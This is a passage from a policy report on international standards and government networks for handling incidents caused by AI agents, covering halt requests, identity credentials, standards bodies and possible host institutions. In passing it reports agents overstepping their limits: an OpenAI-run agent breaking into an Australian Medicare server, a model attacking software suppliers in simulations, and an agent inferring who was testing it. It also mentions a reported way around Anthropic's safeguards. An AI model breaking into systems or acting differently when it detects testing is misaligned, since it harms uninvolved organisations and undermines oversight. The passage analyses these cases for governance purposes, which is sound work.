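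An allied standard could give victims a right to request a halt, receive confirmation that it worked, and get help with the cleanup. AISI gave some of that help in July, working with the software platform GitHub to remove material its agent had left there and notify the users involved. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* reports that the British government also plans to examine how to support people affected by agent incidents. The operator should have to finish the cleanup, or agree on a plan for it with the victim, before restarting the agent.

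A university laboratory or a two-person evaluation company may reasonably worry about the cost. Some of the necessary software is free. AISI has published a playbook, with open-source code for much of its testing system, that it says a single researcher can use. But a small group would still have to pay someone to be on call overnight. The requirements should therefore depend on what the agent can do and what it can access. A weak model on a machine with no network connection needs little more than a log. Anyone who gives a highly capable model internet access with its safeguards off should meet the full standard or rent an environment that does, because otherwise the risk falls on people who never agreed to take part in the test.

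Evaluators also worry that strict isolation makes their tests less informative. AISI had allowed internet access because human attackers have it, and a test without it might underestimate what a model can do. Simulations can provide some of that realism and let testers observe attacks without exposing a real company to them. In September, for example, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra launched unsanctioned attacks on software suppliers in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

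However, a model that recognises a simulation may behave differently in it. In April, AISI described an agent in one of its sandboxes that worked out which organisation was testing it. After the July runs, AISI could not say with certainty when its agents realised they were acting in the real world. Some tests may therefore need a live connection. A standard could allow one when the evaluator explains in writing why a simulation would not be enough, limits which systems the agent can reach, and has someone watching who can stop it.

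## Which standards bodies could write the technical specifications?

A signed request to halt the logistics firm's agent is useless if the firm's software cannot read it. The request therefore needs an agreed format, as do the agent's credential, the record of its delegated authority, the revocation signal and the incident form. Governments usually leave standards bodies to write these formats. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) and the OpenID Foundation are furthest ahead on the parts that a customs service would need first, but neither can easily give its texts the formal international status that some governments want before they make a standard compulsory.

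### From draft to rule

A specification begins as a draft, which a working group debates and revises. Separate teams then write software from it without sharing code, and check whether their programs work together. If one team's server rejects another team's valid credential, the text may be ambiguous, and the working group can clarify it. The standards body then publishes a stable version. Developers can still ignore it until a government or a large buyer refers to it in guidance, a purchasing rule or a law.

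That reference is often to a profile, because a general standard leaves many choices open. The OpenID Foundation wrote a strict profile of OAuth, called FAPI, for banking and other sensitive uses, and tests for whether products conform to it. Australia's rules for sharing bank customers' data refer to an earlier version of FAPI. In June 2026, years after those rules took effect, Study Group 17, the security committee of the intergovernmental ITU, moved FAPI 2.0 to the last stage before approval as an ITU standard, according to a meeting summary from the ITU (2026).

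A government can speed up standards work by bringing a nearly finished text. Britain published a voluntary code of practice on AI security in January 2025, and ETSI, a European standards body for telecommunications, turned it into a technical specification by April. The allies could try the same with their May guidance on agents, although they would first have to replace its general advice with testable requirements.

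### Who decides, and how quickly

| Body | Who decides | Who can take part | Speed | Most relevant work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IETF | Participants, by "rough consensus" | Anyone | Often several years | Agent authentication and cross-border delegation |
| OpenID Foundation | Members, by vote | Anyone who signs its intellectual property agreement can join a working group | Up to 60 days of public review before a final vote | Revocation signals and FAPI |
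| FIDO Alliance | Member organisations | Members | Under two years from launch to its first specifications | Passkeys, which could confirm a person's approval |
| ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 | National standards bodies, one vote each | Experts whom those bodies appoint | Typically about three years | AI terminology and management |
| ETSI | Members, or national bodies for full European standards | Mostly members | Months for some specifications, longer for European standards | Baseline security requirements for AI |
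| CEN-CENELEC | European national standards bodies | Experts whom those bodies appoint | Missed an April 2025 target for AI Act standards | Standards supporting the AI Act |
| ITU | Member states | Members and invited experts, with some open groups | Full meetings roughly every six months | 25 work items on agents |

The slower bodies have legal advantages. World Trade Organization rules require governments to base technical regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist. Texts from ISO, the IEC and the ITU clearly count as international standards, while an industry group's text is easier to dispute. In the EU, companies that follow certain standards from CEN, CENELEC or ETSI are presumed to comply with the parts of the law those standards cover. An IETF specification would not have that effect unless one of those three bodies adopted it.

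Governments can also influence the faster bodies, but only by sending engineers, as the NSA did for the IETF's specification on carrying authority across borders.

### The IETF's drafts in late 2026

In January, a participant argued in the IETF's *Agentic AI communications* (2026) that people's conversations with their own agents need little standardisation because each product handles them differently. Agents that contact tools or other agents, as in the customs declaration, do need it because they often cross from one organisation to another.

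*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) is the most directly relevant draft. Its six authors work for companies including Amazon Web Services, OpenAI and Okta. It describes how to use OAuth and WIMSE, the IETF project on software identity, for agents, and proposes no new protocol. Lombardo argues for this approach in *Assembly Required*, on the grounds that identity specialists have spent most of two decades building and testing the existing tools.

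By 9 September the WIMSE working group had adopted and renamed the draft by Kasselman and colleagues. The group now controls the text but has not yet approved it. The July version was "informational", the IETF's label for a document that gives advice rather than setting a standard. A government could cite it in guidance, but would struggle to test a product against it. The standards it builds on are also unfinished. In April the IETF's *Workload Identity in Multi System Environments (wimse)* listed seven active drafts, including one on the basic architecture, last revised in March.

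Customs may also need to find out which agents exist and what they can do. A proposed group called DAWN would build a decentralised way to discover agents across organisations, possibly using the system that translates website names into addresses. APNIC's *AI, IPv6, and the future Internet at IETF 126* (2026) reports that the idea won enough support in July to continue, and that a formal proposal is expected at the IETF's next meeting in November.

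A broader plan for agent communication ran into more trouble. On 23 July the IETF asked participants at a meeting in Vienna and online whether to form a working group called agentproto. According to draft minutes from the IETF (2026), 154 said yes and 51 said no in a non-binding show of hands. Only 38 thought the proposed scope was correct, and 124 disagreed. While 137 people offered to write or review drafts, only 42 said they were willing to implement the result. The shortage of implementers is the most worrying result, because a protocol must be built before interoperability tests can expose its mistakes.

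One participant, Naveed Ihsanullah, pointed out that the proposal promised audit trails but left identity to WIMSE and OAuth, whose credentials expire when the work is done. He asked whether anyone would specify a lasting record of who owned the agent. Customs officials investigating a false declaration six months later would need that record, and the accountable legal entity in the shared profile is one way to provide it. Another participant said the American Bar Association was interested in how the protocols would designate legal liability. Allied governments that want the protocols to include a field for the accountable legal entity will probably have to ask for it.

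### The ITU's long list

Biometric Update reports that Study Group 17's work items on agents grew from eight to 25 in a year. ITU's *LS update of SG17 on Agentic AI* (2026), a letter to the IETF, says that 17 of them were added at the plenary of 1 to 10 June. The study group approved no agent standard at that meeting, but one text, on security requirements for AI systems generally, reached the formal consultation that precedes approval. Across all its subjects, the group accepted 71 of the 78 new items that members proposed, so acceptance of an item is a weak sign that a standard will follow.

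Some of the items are nevertheless close to what an allied framework needs. One would define a common data model for an agent's identity, including its links to whoever controls it. Another would describe a signed "manifest" that binds the agent to the purpose its operator declared. But six of the 25 items come from the group's identity team alone, ranging from decentralised identifiers to a "telco-grade" scheme for telephone networks. Another ITU committee, Study Group 21, has its own text on agents working together. A Ukrainian company, Management Company Elixir, responds to that text in *Proposed reply to SG21 liaison statement on Recommendation ITU-T F.748.93* (2026).

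Study Group 17 has noticed the risk of duplication and asked the IETF to map where their projects overlap. It also offered one of its own drafts as the starting point for a common set of identity standards. The IETF replied on 1 September (ITU, 2026). In July the study group also wrote to the OpenID Foundation (ITU, *LS on the SG17 Agentic AI security and trust standardization programme*, 2026), and the ITU lists the ISO/IEC committees on security and AI as recipients of the same letter. All of them received an invitation to a new, more open ITU group.

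The ITU (2026) launched the Focus Group on Trust and Identity for Humans and Agentic AI on 9 July. Its planned work includes definitions, reference architectures and a roadmap for later standards. According to the ITU, anyone from a member country can join for free with a user account, whereas Study Group 17's plenaries are open only to members and invited experts. The focus group's first in-person meeting is due to start at UNESCO in Paris on 30 November, followed by meetings in Geneva in January 2027 and Dubai in May.

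Biometric Update reports that a consensus of 54 governments backed the group, but the ITU's announcement does not give that figure. It may only count the governments represented when Study Group 17 created the group. Biometric Update also reports that 53 countries and territories registered for the June plenary. Going along with a proposal at a meeting is much weaker support than promising to use the group's results.

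The focus group's job is also narrow, because the ITU's terms of reference exclude agent protocols, AI governance and the content of national digital identities. Its members must agree on reports by consensus and then hand them to Study Group 17, so any resulting standard is unlikely before late 2027. The Next Web (2026) points out that the ITU cannot enforce its standards and that companies will have set their own by then. The group's most valuable product could be one of the studies its terms suggest, on how countries can trust each other's identity systems while keeping control of their own. Few companies have a reason to do that study, which would examine ICAO's arrangements, among others.

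### What has the US initiative delivered?

The US government prefers to let industry lead. On 17 February 2026, CAISI, the NIST center since renamed CAISSI, set out three aims in NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*. The first was to help industry develop agent standards and promote US leadership in international standards bodies. The other two were to support open-source protocols and to fund research on agent security and identity.

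NIST plans to hold meetings, look for gaps and publish voluntary guidelines to inform industry's work, but not to write the final formats itself (*AI Agent Standards Initiative*, 2026). The National Science Foundation funds work on the security of open-source protocols. The initiative is therefore a source of ideas and expertise for the IETF and similar bodies rather than an alternative to them.

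At launch, NIST invited comments through two consultations, one on agent security and one on identity and authorization. The first led to a published summary of the responses, and the second to October's ten design tenets. NIST has also held a workshop on AI incidents and helped write the October practices on control incidents. This work is useful, but a developer in country B still could not use any of it to build an agent that country C's customs server would recognise. The demonstration with commercial products, and the practice guide that should follow it, will be a better test of the initiative.

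Allies may be uneasy about NIST's aims. NIST says it wants to make agents interoperable and to continue "cementing U.S. dominance at the technological frontier". A good open standard could serve both aims, since American companies would sell products that use it. The aims would conflict if the easiest format for American vendors required everyone else to depend on American issuers.

### Is China's standard a rival?

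China has its own national standard on agent interconnection, meaning how agents from different makers connect and work together. Whether it competes with allied standards depends more on who has to use it than on its text. Chinese national standards can be mandatory or recommended, and even a recommended one can become hard to avoid if regulators or state-owned buyers ask for it.

One reason to treat it as a rival is the size of China's market. Companies that build for that market first may export the same format with their cloud services and telecommunications equipment, and a country that buys the equipment may find the allied format expensive to add. Allied governments would also worry if the exported format relied on issuers or registries under Chinese control.

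However, Chinese companies are also helping to write the international standards. Employees of China Mobile, Huawei and Alibaba presented the agentproto proposal alongside people from Nokia and Cisco, and an Alibaba employee told the meeting that the company was deploying the Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic developed. In June, Study Group 17 named a Huawei employee as vice-chair of the new focus group. The companies may be trying to steer the international work as well as join it, but they would have little reason to do so if they intended to rely only on a separate Chinese system.

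Country C will also receive goods from China, and perhaps customs declarations from Chinese agents. Its officials would benefit from being able to read those agents' credentials, even if they decided not to trust the issuer. As with the passport directory, allies could map the Chinese format to their own and still choose their trust anchors separately. They should more firmly resist any design that requires a live query to a server in China to read a credential, because the query would reveal who was dealing with whom.

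### If the formats split

Suppose country B adopts one identity format and country C another. The logistics firm can give its agent two credentials, which is a nuisance for the firm and a bigger problem for a small developer. Having two credentials is more serious when something goes wrong, because withdrawing one leaves the other working. Officials in C may ask B to halt an agent under a name that B's systems do not recognise, and investigators may count one agent as two.

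A gateway can solve part of this problem by checking the original credential, translating its fields into the other format and signing a new credential. The cross-border specification for OAuth already does something similar for permissions, with one server in each country. But more gateways are needed if there is no common format to translate into. At the Vienna meeting, Suhas Nandakumar described dozens of agent frameworks, each with its own way of carrying messages. Connecting them directly would require a translator for every pair, just as pairwise recognition requires an agreement for every pair of countries. With a common format, each framework would need only one translator.

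The gateway cannot reliably supply information missing from the original credential. If country B's format has no entry for the accountable legal entity, the translated credential will either omit it or contain a guess. The gateway also cannot make B and C agree on what "verified" means. Customs sees the gateway's signature instead of the original issuer's, so anyone who compromises the gateway can forge credentials for every agent that uses it.

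Translation also makes revocation less reliable, because a translated credential, like an exchanged token, can remain valid after the original has expired or been revoked. A usable gateway would therefore attach the original credential, make the new one expire no later than the original, and pass on any revocation immediately. Gateways that followed these rules could allow trade to continue between allies that had already chosen different formats, but they are a poor reason to choose different formats.

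### Selecting standards or negotiating them

Some argue that governments should select from what industry has already built and write only the profile. Others want an intergovernmental body to set the standards, so that countries without large technology companies also have a say. Biometric Update reports that Singapore's foreign minister pointed to the ITU for technical standards when he proposed a UN convention in September.

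History mostly supports the first position. Study Group 17's chair, Arnaud Taddei, compares the task to developing the Open Systems Interconnection (OSI) model, according to the ITU. International standards bodies began developing OSI, an ambitious plan for computer networks, in the late 1970s. The US government began requiring it in federal purchases in 1990, but by then engineers had a simpler set of working protocols, which became the basis of the internet. OSI is now used mainly to describe networks.

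But the ITU also produced X.509, a very successful standard that defines the certificates behind secure websites. The IETF later wrote the profile for using those certificates on the internet. An intergovernmental standard can therefore last for decades if it defines a stable data format and engineers elsewhere can adapt it.

Representation is the best argument for the ITU. World Bank client countries made up 32 of the 53 countries and territories registered at its June plenary. Anyone may join an IETF mailing list, but following dozens of drafts takes staff that a small customs agency doesn't have. The companies that do send people often sell the products the drafts cover, and they have less reason than governments to care about a field stating who is legally responsible.

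Both positions face the objection that a standard written too early can lock in a poor design, because replacing it later means changing every product that uses it. At the Vienna meeting, Stephen Farrell said the authorization information agents would exchange was very complicated, and nobody had shown it could be handled safely. He suggested that the IETF wait for a proof of concept and then fill the gaps. Another participant noted that the next version of the Model Context Protocol would remove its built-in sessions, which linked one request to the next. A government that had written those sessions into a purchasing rule would now be requiring a feature the protocol's own developers had dropped.

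Taddei says agents already act without verifiable identity, proof of authority or defined limits. Governments are deploying agents too. Abu Dhabi's service renews disability cards and trade licences before they expire, and Ukraine's lets citizens request income certificates by chat.

The World Bank also advises governments not to wait, but its recommendations do not require them to pick a format. Eichholtzer wants them to map their existing identity systems, business registers and rules on representation, decide who may grant and withdraw authority, and test one transaction from start to finish. All of this work would still be useful if the format changed. The bank uses international standards when it sets purchasing requirements for its projects, so a poor standard could spread quickly to countries with little money to replace it.

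Allies would do better to select profiles of industry standards now for the proven parts, such as certificates, signed tokens and short expiry times. They should leave the newer protocols for communication between agents out of binding rules until independent products can use them to work together. Each profile should have a version number, a review date and a transition period in which services accept both the old and new versions. Once a profile works, governments can take it to the ITU or ISO for formal status, as has happened with FAPI.

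The customs declaration would make a reasonable first trial. Countries B and C could each hire a different company to build from the same draft profile, then test whether C's server accepts B's agent, rejects an altered mandate and detects a revocation in time. If the two products failed to connect, the drafters could correct the profile before either country wrote it into law.

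## Which government networks could host the framework, and should it stop at allies?

Two countries testing a customs profile could manage with a shared folder and each other's phone numbers, but twenty would need one or more host bodies to keep the shared records current and make sure urgent messages reach someone who can act. No existing network seems able to do all of this well. The Five Eyes cyber agencies are best placed to pass on urgent alerts, and the OECD is best placed to maintain definitions and statistics. The parts of the framework that involve no secrets should be open to countries outside the alliance.

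### What a host would have to do

Maintaining the definitions is the slowest job. If one country records the amended customs declaration at level 2 and another at level 1, someone has to resolve the difference, publish the decision and update the text. Many countries can take part in this work because none of it is secret.

For the contact list, each country would name a duty officer and an official with the legal power to order a halt. The list is short but hard to keep accurate because people change jobs, so the host should call the numbers without warning several times a year. Australia lacked even its own entries for such a list. Walayat Hussain of the Australian Catholic University told The Straits Times in September that the government should set up a contact for technology companies.

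Sharing confidential reports requires an encrypted channel and rules about who may read them. Cyber teams already label messages under the Traffic Light Protocol, whose colours show how widely a recipient may pass on the contents. A host could adopt those labels immediately.

The list of trusted issuers is public, but an error in it could admit impostors or block legitimate agents. If each country signs its own entries, the host cannot forge them. The host could still omit an entry, so other countries should hold copies and compare them.

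The host would also run exercises. In one, a harmless test agent might amend a dummy declaration in country C while officials time how long it takes to reach the logistics firm in country B. Hussain wants Australia to attack its own systems regularly with AI agents as well as human experts, because agents improve every few months. Exercises between countries should be repeated regularly for the same reason.

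Splitting these jobs makes sense because a company would hesitate to send details of an unfixed weakness to an organisation that publishes most of its work, and researchers would struggle to check incident statistics kept by an intelligence agency.

### The candidates compared

| Candidate | Members | Present mandate | Secretariat | Handling of secrets | Record on agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
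| Five Eyes cyber agencies | Five countries | Cyber defence and joint advice | No central one, but permanent national staff | Strong | The joint guidance of May 2026 |
| Five Country Ministerial | The same five | Home affairs and security policy | The host country changes | Strong | Discussion of AI risks, but no agent standard |
| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | Nine countries and the EU at its founding | The science of testing AI | Britain coordinates | Untested as a group | Joint agent tests |
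| G7 and its Hiroshima process | Seven countries and the EU, with a wider group of supporters | Voluntary reporting by AI developers | None, but the OECD helps | Limited in the Hiroshima process | A policy paper on agents |
| OECD | 38 countries | Economic policy, standards and statistics | Large and permanent | Suited to confidential data, less so to urgent alerts | Incident definitions and a reporting framework that could cover agents |

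The cyber agencies are strongest at exchanging secret information, where the other candidates are weakest. Digital Policy Alert's *Five Eyes cyber security agencies issued statement on cyber risks* (2026) lists the Australian Signals Directorate and its Canadian and New Zealand counterparts among the signatories of a June statement. These three agencies also collect intelligence and have exchanged secrets with their partners for decades. Britain and Canada already plan to use Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting under their AI partnership.

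So far, however, the agencies' joint public work on AI has consisted of advice. In the June statement, they recommended five steps to business leaders, including faster patching and rehearsing incident response (Muncaster, 2026, *Five Eyes Group Issues Urgent Call to Tackle Frontier AI Threats*). None of the steps covers how one government should alert another.

The Five Country Ministerial, a meeting of the five countries' home affairs, interior and security ministers, could give them that task. AI is a recent addition to its agenda. The UK government's *Five Country Ministerial 2025* (2025) listed the topics as border security, child sexual abuse, terrorism and foreign interference. A year later in Sydney, Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said AI's growing capacity to cause harm "dominated" the talks, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Five Eyes Nations Discuss AI To Combat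 Terrorism, Organised Crime*.

The Sydney communiqué, published in the Australian Department of Home Affairs' *Five Country Ministerial 2026* (2026), has three paragraphs on AI. The ministers promised to work with industry on "timely access to frontier models". They discussed which model characteristics might require extra government scrutiny and shared lessons from their national tabletop exercises, in which officials talk through an imagined emergency. They did not announce an alert channel, a contact list or a standard for agents.

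The ministers discussed AI emergencies at a meeting in Australia on 25 and 26 August. OpenAI had discovered the agent's break-in to a Medicare server two weeks earlier but didn't tell Australia until about two weeks after the meeting, and apparently none of the ministers knew about it. Governments in a network can share information about an incident only if at least one of them has been told.

The International Network has more relevant technical experience. It began in 2024 as a network of AI safety institutes from Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In July 2025 it published a joint exercise in testing agents. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the United Kingdom led the one on cybersecurity. The aim was to find out how countries could test agents in comparable ways, including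 in several languages, rather than to rank the models.

That is good preparation for running exercises, but an urgent alert needs staff who are on call and have authority over networks. The institutes' budgets are also very unequal. Australia's has A$30 million over four years, or A$7.5 million a year, while Britain's has about A$120 million a year, The Straits Times reports. Sharing the work equally would overwhelm some members. DSIT (2026), Britain's technology department, describes the network as a way to share best practice, which is probably the role that suits it best.

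The G7 has political weight but no permanent staff. Japan launched the G7's Hiroshima AI Process in 2023, and developers now publish reports through it on how they manage risk. These are not incident reports, and the G7 (2025) describes the system as based on "voluntary actions by AI providers". In May 2026 the G7 (2026) digital ministers praised a revised version. The process also has a Friends Group of supporting countries, which now includes more developing countries, according to Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Results of the G7 Digital and Technology Ministerial Meeting* (2026). But the ministers mentioned agents only when noting a French-led policy paper.

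They did plan to discuss with the OECD and members of the International Network how to make methods of assessing AI risk more comparable. If those discussions also covered incidents, they could produce an agreed definition of an incident. Much would depend on the United States, which takes over the G7 presidency in 2027 and will set the group's agenda.

The OECD has the staff that the G7 lacks. It already has definitions and a 29-point reporting framework, and it is responsible for supporting the Hiroshima reports. It also has long experience persuading governments to count things the same way. However, it decides slowly and has no authority over anyone's computer systems. Neither China nor Singapore is a member, although some non-members have adopted its AI principles.

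### Three divisions of labour

The three arrangements below are sketches. None would have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI noticed the Medicare break-in, and none would help unless the operator had a duty to report. The comparison therefore assumes that OpenAI had to send an alert within 72 hours of its discovery on 11 August.

Under one arrangement, the cyber agencies would handle the contact list and urgent reports, the OECD would keep the definitions and statistics, and the International Network would design the exercises. One cyber agency could publish the list of trusted issuers while the others held copies.

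In the Medicare case, OpenAI's alert would have reached a duty officer at the Australian Signals Directorate by 14 August, and the ministers in Sydney would have had a real case to discuss. The Directorate could also have asked its four partners to check their own statistics portals. Months later, the OECD would have received a summary without the technical details and counted the case as one incident, even if the Australian and American reports described it differently.

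The weakness appears if the portal belongs to a country outside the Five Eyes, because partners generally need the originating country's permission before passing on its intelligence. If officials in Washington classified the alert, they might be unable to send it to Singapore quickly. The first alert should therefore stay unclassified, with any classified assessment in a separate document.

Another option is a small joint office that would do all five jobs and be funded by the countries that use it, as the passport directory is. OpenAI would have sent one message to the office, which would have identified Australia as the server's owner and called the Australian duty officer. This would have solved the problem of the public tips inbox, because companies would need to know only one address. Singapore or Kenya could have had the same service.

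But the office would hold details of unrepaired weaknesses from many countries, making it an attractive target for spies. Governments would also have to agree on its location, budget and legal powers, which could easily take two years, with no service in the meantime. The office looks like a poor place to start, though it might eventually be a good home for the contact and issuer lists, which contain few secrets.

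Governments could also rely on bilateral agreements, some of which already exist. Australia and Britain signed a memorandum on 25 May, less than a month before the Medicare break-in. According to the Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026), they aim to share information on new AI capabilities, risks and ways of testing systems. The agreement could not help with the break-in because the company that knew about it was American and had told neither government.

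An agreement between Australia and OpenAI would have been more useful. Singapore has a similar agreement with Anthropic, though The Straits Times reports that it gives Singapore no priority access to unreleased models. Such deals can start quickly, but 20 countries and ten developers would need 200 of them, one for each pair. They would also leave out operators such as the logistics firm, which no foreign government would think to approach before something went wrong.

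Dividing the work between the cyber agencies and the OECD is the best of these options for the next year or two. The agencies already have duty officers and secure channels, and the OECD has definitions. The main defect is the membership, which the countries involved could correct without creating a new institution.

### Why begin with allies?

Allies can begin sooner because they have less to negotiate. A company's report may reveal a security hole in a government server, and officials will be more willing to share the report with a country that already protects their secrets. Similarly, if country C asks country B to stop an agent, B's officials have to decide within an hour whether the request is honest, and they will decide faster if they have worked with C's officials before.

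The suggested time limits and severity levels are guesses, and five governments could also correct them after an exercise that goes badly more easily than 190 could. *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm* (Donmez, 2026) reports that Annalena Baerbock, president of the UN General Assembly, told governments not to wait for a structure that all 193 member states accept. She was speaking mainly about child safety, but she also said that countries acting together could shape AI governance before a global framework existed.

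A recent UN vote shows how hard it would be to agree on a global framework. On 25 November, a General Assembly committee approved a Russian draft resolution affirming the UN's role in convening countries on non-military uses of AI. The vote was 79 to 57 with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), though CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026) gives 42 abstentions. The full Assembly is due to consider the text in December.

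The United States, the EU, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and Japan objected. A Russian diplomat quoted by CNews attributed the objections to Western resistance to sharing technology and preventing monopolies. Canada, also speaking for Australia and New Zealand, said its objections were mainly procedural. The vote is therefore weak evidence of any country's views on incident reporting, but it shows that countries disagree about where to hold the discussion.

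Allies do not always take the same side on AI governance. Only the United States and Paraguay voted against the General Assembly's appointment of a scientific panel on AI, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026). The US representative called the panel and the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance a "significant overreach", while Australia, Canada, Norway and South Korea joined a European statement welcoming the panel. A framework for allies would need its own membership rule, because these governments divide differently on different AI questions.

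### Why allies are not enough

An agent chooses a server because it holds something useful, and has no reason to consider which countries the server's owner is allied with. If the Medicare agent had been looking for figures on skin medicines in Kenya, it might have broken into a Kenyan portal. The operator's duty to tell the victim should not depend on whether Kenya belongs to an intelligence partnership.

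Including the countries where the main developers are based matters more than the number of members. American companies ran the agents in all five cases in the earlier table. An alliance of forty countries without the United States would have had no government with direct authority over any of those companies at home. The United States and Australia alone could have dealt with the Medicare breach. On this measure, the United States is the most important member, and China is the most important country outside the group.

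This also limits what the largest recent initiative can achieve. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) has 22 signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission, including both Finland's president and its prime minister. The signatories want common standards, shared incident reports and mandatory testing of models before release. They also want UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene countries when AI reaches certain levels of capability.

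Neither the United States nor China signed the Call, and Britain and France were not among the first signatories, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). Of the Five Eyes countries, only Australia and Canada signed. The Call is not binding and creates no agency. Its signatories include countries outside the Five Eyes, such as Singapore, Kenya and South Africa, and other countries can still join. The list of signatories is therefore useful for deciding which countries to invite, but the Call would be a poor host because it has no staff or procedures.

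The two founders have different ideas about where to take it. President Alexander Stubb of Finland prefers something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inside the UN, but wants to keep other options open so that countries do not reject the idea because of the UN connection. DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”* reports that Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, would welcome the G7, or the G20 under Britain's coming presidency, taking it up, since both are more focused than the UN. The G20 has the advantage of including the United States and China. Neither group has a permanent secretariat, so either could commission the work but somebody else would have to do it.

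### What could the UN add?

UN Secretary-General António Guterres has backed exploring an international institution, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026). Singapore's September proposal for a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards is more definite. A framework convention usually sets general duties and leaves details to later agreements, as the UN's climate convention did. Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, pointed to the IAEA as a model for verification. He wants to start with scientific cooperation because countries do not trust one another enough for more, Biometric Update reports.

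His starting point is sensible, but the IAEA comparison may mislead people about agents. Nuclear inspectors can count material that is hard to make and hide. An agent can run as dozens of copies on rented machines and be gone within hours. An inspector arriving the next week could examine logs and test the operator's controls, but would have no physical material to measure. Verification would probably work better for the large computing centres that train models than for the agents that businesses run.

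By 23 November, 58 legislators from 36 countries had supported the proposal by signing a declaration by Parliamentarians for Global Action, which asks the General Assembly to start negotiations. The group argues that countries without large AI companies are putting AI into public services but have no say over how others build or release it. This is the best reason to include these countries in decisions about definitions, rather than only send them alerts.

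On 15 December the General Assembly will hold an informal plenary on responsible AI. Biometric Update describes the meeting as a way to build political support for the next Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in May 2027, so it is unlikely to choose a host for the framework. Governments that want an agent framework could still use the meeting to ask every country to name a contact point, which requires no treaty.

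Representatives of 170 countries came to the Dialogue's first session in Geneva in July, according to Donmez. But they have different priorities from the governments now worrying about escaped agents. IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026) reports that governments were the only group to put building national capacity first in the written submissions, while most other groups ranked safety first. A small customs service with two security staff cannot answer alerts at night, however good the international rules are. Zambia abstained in the November committee vote because nobody had secured the money for poorer countries to take a meaningful part in the next Dialogue.

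Wealthier members of a framework would therefore have to pay for some of the capacity they want others to have. A regional duty desk shared by several countries would cost less than a separate desk in each capital. It could receive an alert, work out which organisation owned the server and wake the right person.

### Washington and Beijing

President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that he rejected any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). At the Security Council the same month, the US representative opposed global governance of AI and shifting responsibility to international organisations. China's representatives called for limits and close cooperation. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, said that the opposing view helped some major powers try to keep their technological lead, CNews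 reports.

Yet within days, on 25 September, the United States announced that the two governments had agreed to a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The announcement followed Trump's summit with President Xi Jinping. The dialogue is called the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" in Washington and the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in Beijing, and the next exchange was due by November.

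The US therefore seems to object to an international body with authority over American companies, not to telling other governments about incidents. That is encouraging for an allied framework built from contacts, formats and voluntary recognition. It also suggests that two countries can keep a line of communication open without trusting each other, as the US and the Soviet Union did when they set up their hotline in 1963, during the Cold War.

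A channel between two governments still leaves other countries dependent on them. If a Chinese company's agent entered a Canadian server, Canada could ask Washington to raise the matter with Beijing, but the request might become tied to a trade dispute or wait until the next meeting. If a Chinese duty office were on the common contact list, Canada could call it directly. It might get no answer, but trying would take little effort. The first alert to a country outside the alliance should give only the system, time and effect, because the method of attack would be useful to a hostile intelligence service.

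### Depending on the United States

An allied framework needs the United States, but its allies would be depending on a government that has restricted their access to AI models. In June 2026, a US directive barred foreign nationals, including those from allied countries, from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The directive followed concern about a reported way around the company's safeguards. Anthropic could not check users' nationality, so it switched both models off, and Americans lost access too.

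Fortune (2026) describes the suspension as compliance with export controls, the laws that restrict sending sensitive goods and technology abroad. It adds that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and divide access into tiers after officials assessed its capabilities. In Fortune's account, the administration was restricting and releasing advanced models with few rules and little transparency.

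Suppose the logistics firm's agent had used Fable 5. It would have stopped for 18 days because of a decision made in a country other than the firm's or the customs service's. The firm might have switched to another model, but this would have created a new version of the agent, which might have needed new checks before country C accepted it. If several companies handling a port's paperwork had used the same model, the port could have slowed down.

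The episode is more reassuring about containment, because one government was able to get two models switched off worldwide. No other government has as much power over the American developers whose agents caused the known incidents. Allies would therefore want the United States to be willing to use that power when an agent was attacking them, and to give them a say in how it used the power against models they relied on.

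A shared rule could require any member that orders a wide suspension to tell the other members' contacts at the same time and give them a reason, an expected duration and a way to ask for exceptions. The contacts could then warn hospitals and ports. The US government might refuse to give the reason if doing so would reveal how to defeat a safeguard, but it could still give the warning. Biometric Update notes that the June directive raised questions about the evidence behind it and how anyone could review it. The government could answer some of those questions by agreeing to explain its evidence to cleared allied officials within, say, a week.

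Better credentials might also have reduced the damage. If Anthropic had been able to recognise allied governments and approved companies, a narrower directive could have left them connected. This would have helped only if Washington had wanted to exempt them, and the foreign nationals covered by the directive presumably included citizens of its closest partners. Two months later the Sydney communiqué promised timely access to advanced models, but it does not protect against another suspension.

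The host should also avoid adding to this dependence. It should keep copies of the contact and issuer lists in at least two countries and have a replacement from another supplier for any AI system that sorts incoming reports. Otherwise a suspension like the one in June could disable the reporting service just when governments needed it.

The US government also prefers voluntary measures, which makes reporting less reliable. It was willing to compel Anthropic to restrict access, but its October practices on incidents are voluntary, and Biometric Update describes the federal process for advanced models as voluntary too. If an American developer decides not to report an incident, the US contact point may have nothing to pass on. State reporting laws do not solve this problem, because they do not require the developer to tell a foreign victim.

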